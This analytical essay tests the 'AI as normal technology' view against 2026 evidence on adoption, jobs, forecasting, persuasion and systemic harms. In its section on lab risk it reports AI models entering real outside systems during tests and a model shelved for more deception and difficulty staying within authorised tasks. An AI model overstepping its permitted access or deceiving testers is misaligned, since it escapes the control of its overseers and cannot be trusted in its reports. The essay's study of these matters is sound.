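
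The comparison with spies assumes that AI will become as formidable as a hostile state, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop it from getting that much power. But they also accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. Their controls therefore have to keep working on systems far more capable than any tested so far, and success with weaker systems is limited evidence that the controls will.

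### Speculative risk and the 2% asteroid

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research or observation could settle whether it is. Their example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on course either to hit or to miss, and the 2% reflected uncertainty about its path, which further measurements resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade, which mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet and which more observation is unlikely to settle.

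The AI Futures Project doesn't think the two kinds of risk can be separated like this. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could also settle much of the question about nuclear war. Forecasters disagree about how likely such a war is, and the middle half of estimates on the prediction site Metaculus for one before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Systemic harms are hard to classify too, since nobody knows whether AI will make people trust one another less. The team fears that the label will lead governments to neglect misalignment, just as some people dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because predictions of a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

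Narayanan and Kapoor want more research to reduce the uncertainty about speculative risks, and they don't tell governments to ignore them. But the asteroid is an unusually convenient example, because astronomers had seven years to measure its path and could do so without making a collision more likely. With AI, people may not find out whether they can control a very capable system until after somebody builds one.

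The standard way to weigh a possible catastrophe against systemic harm is to multiply the damage from each by its probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that systemic harm is certain and does 2% as much damage as a catastrophe would. If the catastrophe does 100 units of damage, the systemic harm does 2.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected cost of catastrophe | Expected cost of systemic harm |
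|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 |

On these numbers, catastrophe weighs more at any probability above 2%. Even someone who mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can reach that threshold. A reader might be 80% sure that AI is normal technology, and think a catastrophe is impossible if it is and 10% likely if it isn't. The overall probability is then 10% of 20%, or 2%, so the two harms weigh the same.

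Money or effort sometimes does more good when spent on the problem with the smaller expected harm, because some problems are easier to reduce than others. In the last row of the table, a policy that cut the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%, would prevent 0.1 units of harm. A policy that cut systemic harm by a tenth would prevent 0.2 units, so it would do more good if both policies cost the same.

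Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing AI policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The downsides of policies are just as uncertain, since restricting AI might even make a catastrophe more likely. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

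For example, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) adds that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about rapid self-improvement. In the illustrative sum, 10% would make catastrophe five times as important as systemic harm. But Hubinger didn't derive the figure from past cases or a model. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside a lab such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

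Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat Hubinger's 10% like an insurer's estimate. But doing without probabilities also creates a problem for their own ranking of systemic harm above catastrophe, which depends on catastrophe being unlikely or hard to address. A government that adopts this ranking assumes one or the other, even if it doesn't state a probability.

### Would strong AGI be normal?

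In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027". The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. At a workshop that July, participants had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines strong AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The two sides' most important agreement is that AI will be broadly normal until strong AGI arrives, but won't be normal at all if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. When a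 machine takes over one task, people usually move to another, but strong AGI would by definition be better at moving to new tasks too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI came that soon, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They think it might survive a more gradual route to strong AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI soon. They think no company can build it in a lab, for example by making language models bigger, because the system would have to learn from use in the real world, and that takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade. Their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, all two to four years later than their medians when they published the scenario in April.

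Both camps thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for it and companies should have to disclose more about their work. Narayanan and Kapoor can support all this without expecting superintelligence, because it can be worth taking precautions against something they don't expect.

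The agreement about strong AGI is partly true by definition, since a machine that does everything better and more cheaply than people could hardly be normal. But it clarifies that the essay ranks systemic harms above catastrophic risk only on the condition that AI is normal technology. If strong AGI arrives within the decade, that condition is false and the ranking no longer applies. The ranking could still be wrong without strong AGI, because a catastrophe may not require it. A model could be good enough at hacking to help someone do enormous damage and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably.

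## Does the evidence fit the normal technology view?

Both camps expect AI to look broadly normal until strong AGI arrives, so an uneventful economy in 2026 gives little reason to favor either view. But Narayanan and Kapoor also make narrower claims about how fast workplaces change, which tasks AI can't do much better than people, and where risk comes from. Those claims can already be checked against events.

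### How far has AI spread?

If diffusion takes decades, we would expect many people to try AI early and few to rely on it for much of their work. Heavy use across most jobs, or quick adoption where mistakes have serious consequences, would count against the view.

The economists behind the 2024 survey that the essay cited have kept repeating it. Their results for Americans aged 18 to 64 appear in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026):

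| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours with AI assistance | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The 2024 figures for adults and for hours are higher than the essay's, so comparing the two columns is safer than comparing the 2026 figures with the essay's.

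Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, people were using AI in only about 6% of their work hours, which fits slow diffusion. The trend is harder to interpret because there are less than two years of data. AI will assist half of all work hours in about 35 years if the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, but in about eight years if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Hours may also become a worse measure of AI use as agents do more work unattended, because an agent might work all afternoon on an instruction that took someone two minutes to write.

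The economists also asked nearly 14,000 workers which tasks they use AI for, and called adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors seem to limit adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although a forecast based on the content of their work would put the figure at 61%. Equitable Growth adds that people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning takes time. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel makes a similar argument in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk he gave to a conference of historians. He argues that most people wait until early adopters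 have shown them what a tool is good for, and he sees nothing unusual in how they are adopting generative AI.

Health care as a whole isn't lagging in AI use. Based on Census Bureau data, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts AI use at 27.6% of health and social care businesses in early October 2026, against 24.6% of all US businesses. This data doesn't refute the claim about high-stakes settings, because a clinic that uses AI to draft appointment reminders counts the same as one that uses it for diagnosis.

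Other counts of businesses give very different totals. More than half of the businesses in payment data from Ramp, a corporate card company, were paying for AI by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used it. The totals differ partly because the Census Bureau's headline rate gives small firms as much weight as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts adoption last winter at 18% of US firms, but at 32% after weighting them by number of employees. It is hard to tell from any of these totals how heavily firms use AI. Executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

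If AI were transforming the economy, the effect would eventually have to appear in productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports 2.1% growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is about the US average since the 1940s. Third-quarter growth was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures vary a lot, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the bureau's release gave no reasons.

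The survey of workers allows a rough estimate of AI's share of productivity growth. Time savings rose by 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters. If workers turned all of that time into extra output, AI added about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. That would be a respectable contribution from one technology, but the estimate relies on workers' own guesses about how much time they saved. It also leaves out any gains from better products or from research that AI speeds up.

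### Jobs and wages

The normal technology view allows for heavy job losses in a few occupations. It would look much less plausible if unemployment rose quickly across the economy while AI took over the work.

That hasn't happened. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell only because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. We can't determine AI's effect from these totals. It may even have increased hiring in places, since investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs that month.

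Surveys of employers show less disruption. In a Census Bureau survey from last winter, 95.7% of firms reported no change in their total employment from AI over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the answers had barely changed in two years, although far more firms were using AI by then. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and about nine in ten also reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives did expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

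Averages like these could hide losses among particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for such losses in records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

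Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. The losses were in occupations where people tend to have AI do tasks for them, not in those where they use it to help with their own work.

This pattern looks a lot like an effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the difference between exposed and other occupations also began before ChatGPT. Higher interest rates are a popular alternative explanation, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

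A Danish study came closer to testing cause and effect because it recorded which workers and employers used AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the latest version of "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 AI-exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the survey answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed for workers who had and hadn't adopted chatbots. The average difference was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Even people who used chatbots every day had no higher pay or shorter hours as a result.

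Work was changing more than pay. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and up to 17% had taken on new ones, such as checking AI's output. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to raise the average. This resembles the early years of factory electrification, when owners had electric motors but had not yet built factories designed around them.

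Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hadn't cut hiring of young workers any more than others had. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but the Danish records stop in December 2024, a year and a half before the American ones, and AI agents have improved enormously since. Comparing employers also misses anything that affects adopters and non-adopters alike. If clients start writing their own advertisements with a chatbot, a marketing agency may stop hiring juniors whether or not it uses AI itself.

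The two studies disagree less than their reputations suggest. Neither found broad job losses, and both found fewer young people in exposed work. Even if AI explains the whole 19% gap, that would fit the essay's prediction that some occupations will suffer badly. The economic argument would look much weaker if employment in exposed work also fell among experienced workers within a few years.

### Forecasting and persuasion

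People can test Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion without waiting to see how AI affects the economy. Their forecasting prediction would be wrong only if AI clearly beat teams of trained humans.

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. The human entrants compete as individuals and many are amateurs, so the contest is not the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

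Professional forecasters and bots were closer in a separate Metaculus comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

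The prediction has held, but only just, because AI has caught up with professional teams without clearly passing them. If people are near the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots should now stay roughly level with them. If the bots instead pull ahead over the next few contests, it will be hard to argue that forecasting is unlike chess. Two seasons of near-ties mildly favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but a year of rapid improvement before that makes it risky to assume the tie will last. Even a lasting tie would matter in practice, because a bot can answer thousands of questions for much less than a team of professionals would charge.

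Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion compares AI with trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. Many experiments on persuasion don't test this, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a political question in a survey. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they discuss a study of dangerous capabilities in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure from AI.

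*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the prediction. People earned money for correct quiz answers while a person or an AI model tried to persuade them to choose particular ones. The model was more persuasive than the humans, even when it argued for wrong answers, and people who believed those answers earned less. But the human persuaders had a financial incentive and no professional training, and the quiz takers thought they were choosing the answer that would pay, which is different from knowingly handing over their savings. The experiment is some evidence against the prediction but doesn't settle it. A proper test would compare AI with experienced salespeople or negotiators when something substantial is at stake, which is difficult to do ethically.

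### Does risk begin with deployment?

The essay's optimism also depends on risks arising when AI is deployed, which leaves time to intervene. A serious incident inside a lab would count against this, while a company catching a bad model before release would support it.

There were examples of both in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had entered real outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving a model access to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that better isolation is the sort of external control they recommend. That reply is reasonable, but it stretches "deployment" to include the lab's own work. Customers, insurers and most regulators have no influence at that stage, so there are fewer chances to intervene than the essay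 suggests.

By contrast, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. The problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. In this case, there was an opportunity to intervene before the model's capabilities led to harm, and OpenAI gave up a planned product to do so. The case also supports the claim that developers can detect deception by testing for it.

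But OpenAI was relying on tests of the model's own behaviour, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in defences outside the model. OpenAI also made the decision itself. One shelved release can't show that a competitor under more pressure would do the same, or that the tests would catch a model better at deception.

### Attackers who don't wait

Slow adoption is even less reassuring about misuse. Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of the argument but not the safety half. As economic evidence, he cited average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. On safety, he worried that AI acquires dangerous abilities that its own developers don't foresee.

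In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the history of computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have been "superhuman" for years, in the sense that no person could check so much code. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but they mainly became tools of defence because defenders had better access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found.

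The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. The older tools find flaws that an attacker then needs skill to exploit, while a language model can also supply some of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the earlier transition was rough, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites and search engines. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk now. Their argument about biological weapons relies on the steps that AI can't do for an attacker, such as obtaining materials and learning laboratory technique.

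They have a stronger argument against Thompson's remedy than against his fear. They estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions on release gain little time unless governments keep tightening them. But if that estimate is right, defenders also have only a few months to prepare for each new capability. The best evidence on this dispute would be whether organisations, especially those with no security staff, fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, while low unemployment is irrelevant to it.

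### Which systemic harms have appeared?

The harms that Narayanan and Kapoor rank highest deserve the same scrutiny as the catastrophes they rank lower. So far, people have measured some of these harms fairly well but have had much less success tracing them to AI.

There is more data on inequality than on the other systemic harms. The shortage of jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI is the clearest candidate for a harm that AI is already causing, though the cause is still in doubt. American hourly wages also rose by less than prices in the year to November 2026 (3% against 3.7%), but that can be explained without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, and the Danish records show no effect on earnings. Neither study covers income from owning shares in AI companies, where much of a shift from wages to capital would appear.

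Unequal access could become a problem too. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. These differences partly reflected whether employers encouraged workers to use AI, and they might lead to unequal gains later. Within the United States, however, age, education and sex explain little of why some workers use AI for more tasks than others.

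The most prominent failed prediction about trust was that AI fakes would mislead voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in a database compiled by the magazine *WIRED*. Half the cases involved no intent to deceive, and some were campaign materials that politicians had used AI to translate or produce. The deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. They concluded that misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on how easily others can supply it.

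This is evidence against one mechanism, and it predates the newest models. A slower loss of trust would be much harder to detect, because Americans' confidence in government and the press had been falling for decades before chatbots existed.

Concentration of power is the hardest of the three to measure. Large firms are adopting AI faster than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census Bureau's October data, in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use among firms that were already more productive. But large firms usually get new technology first, and these figures don't show that AI has increased their market share or their influence over governments.

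Power over AI itself is a more direct concern, and the evidence on it is mixed. If free models are only months behind, the leading companies' technical advantage is temporary, which should limit the power they gain from it. But those companies still have the computing power and the customers. Governments can also gain power over the companies. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor call it concerning that the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and they fear that licensing would let officials decide what AI research people may publish.
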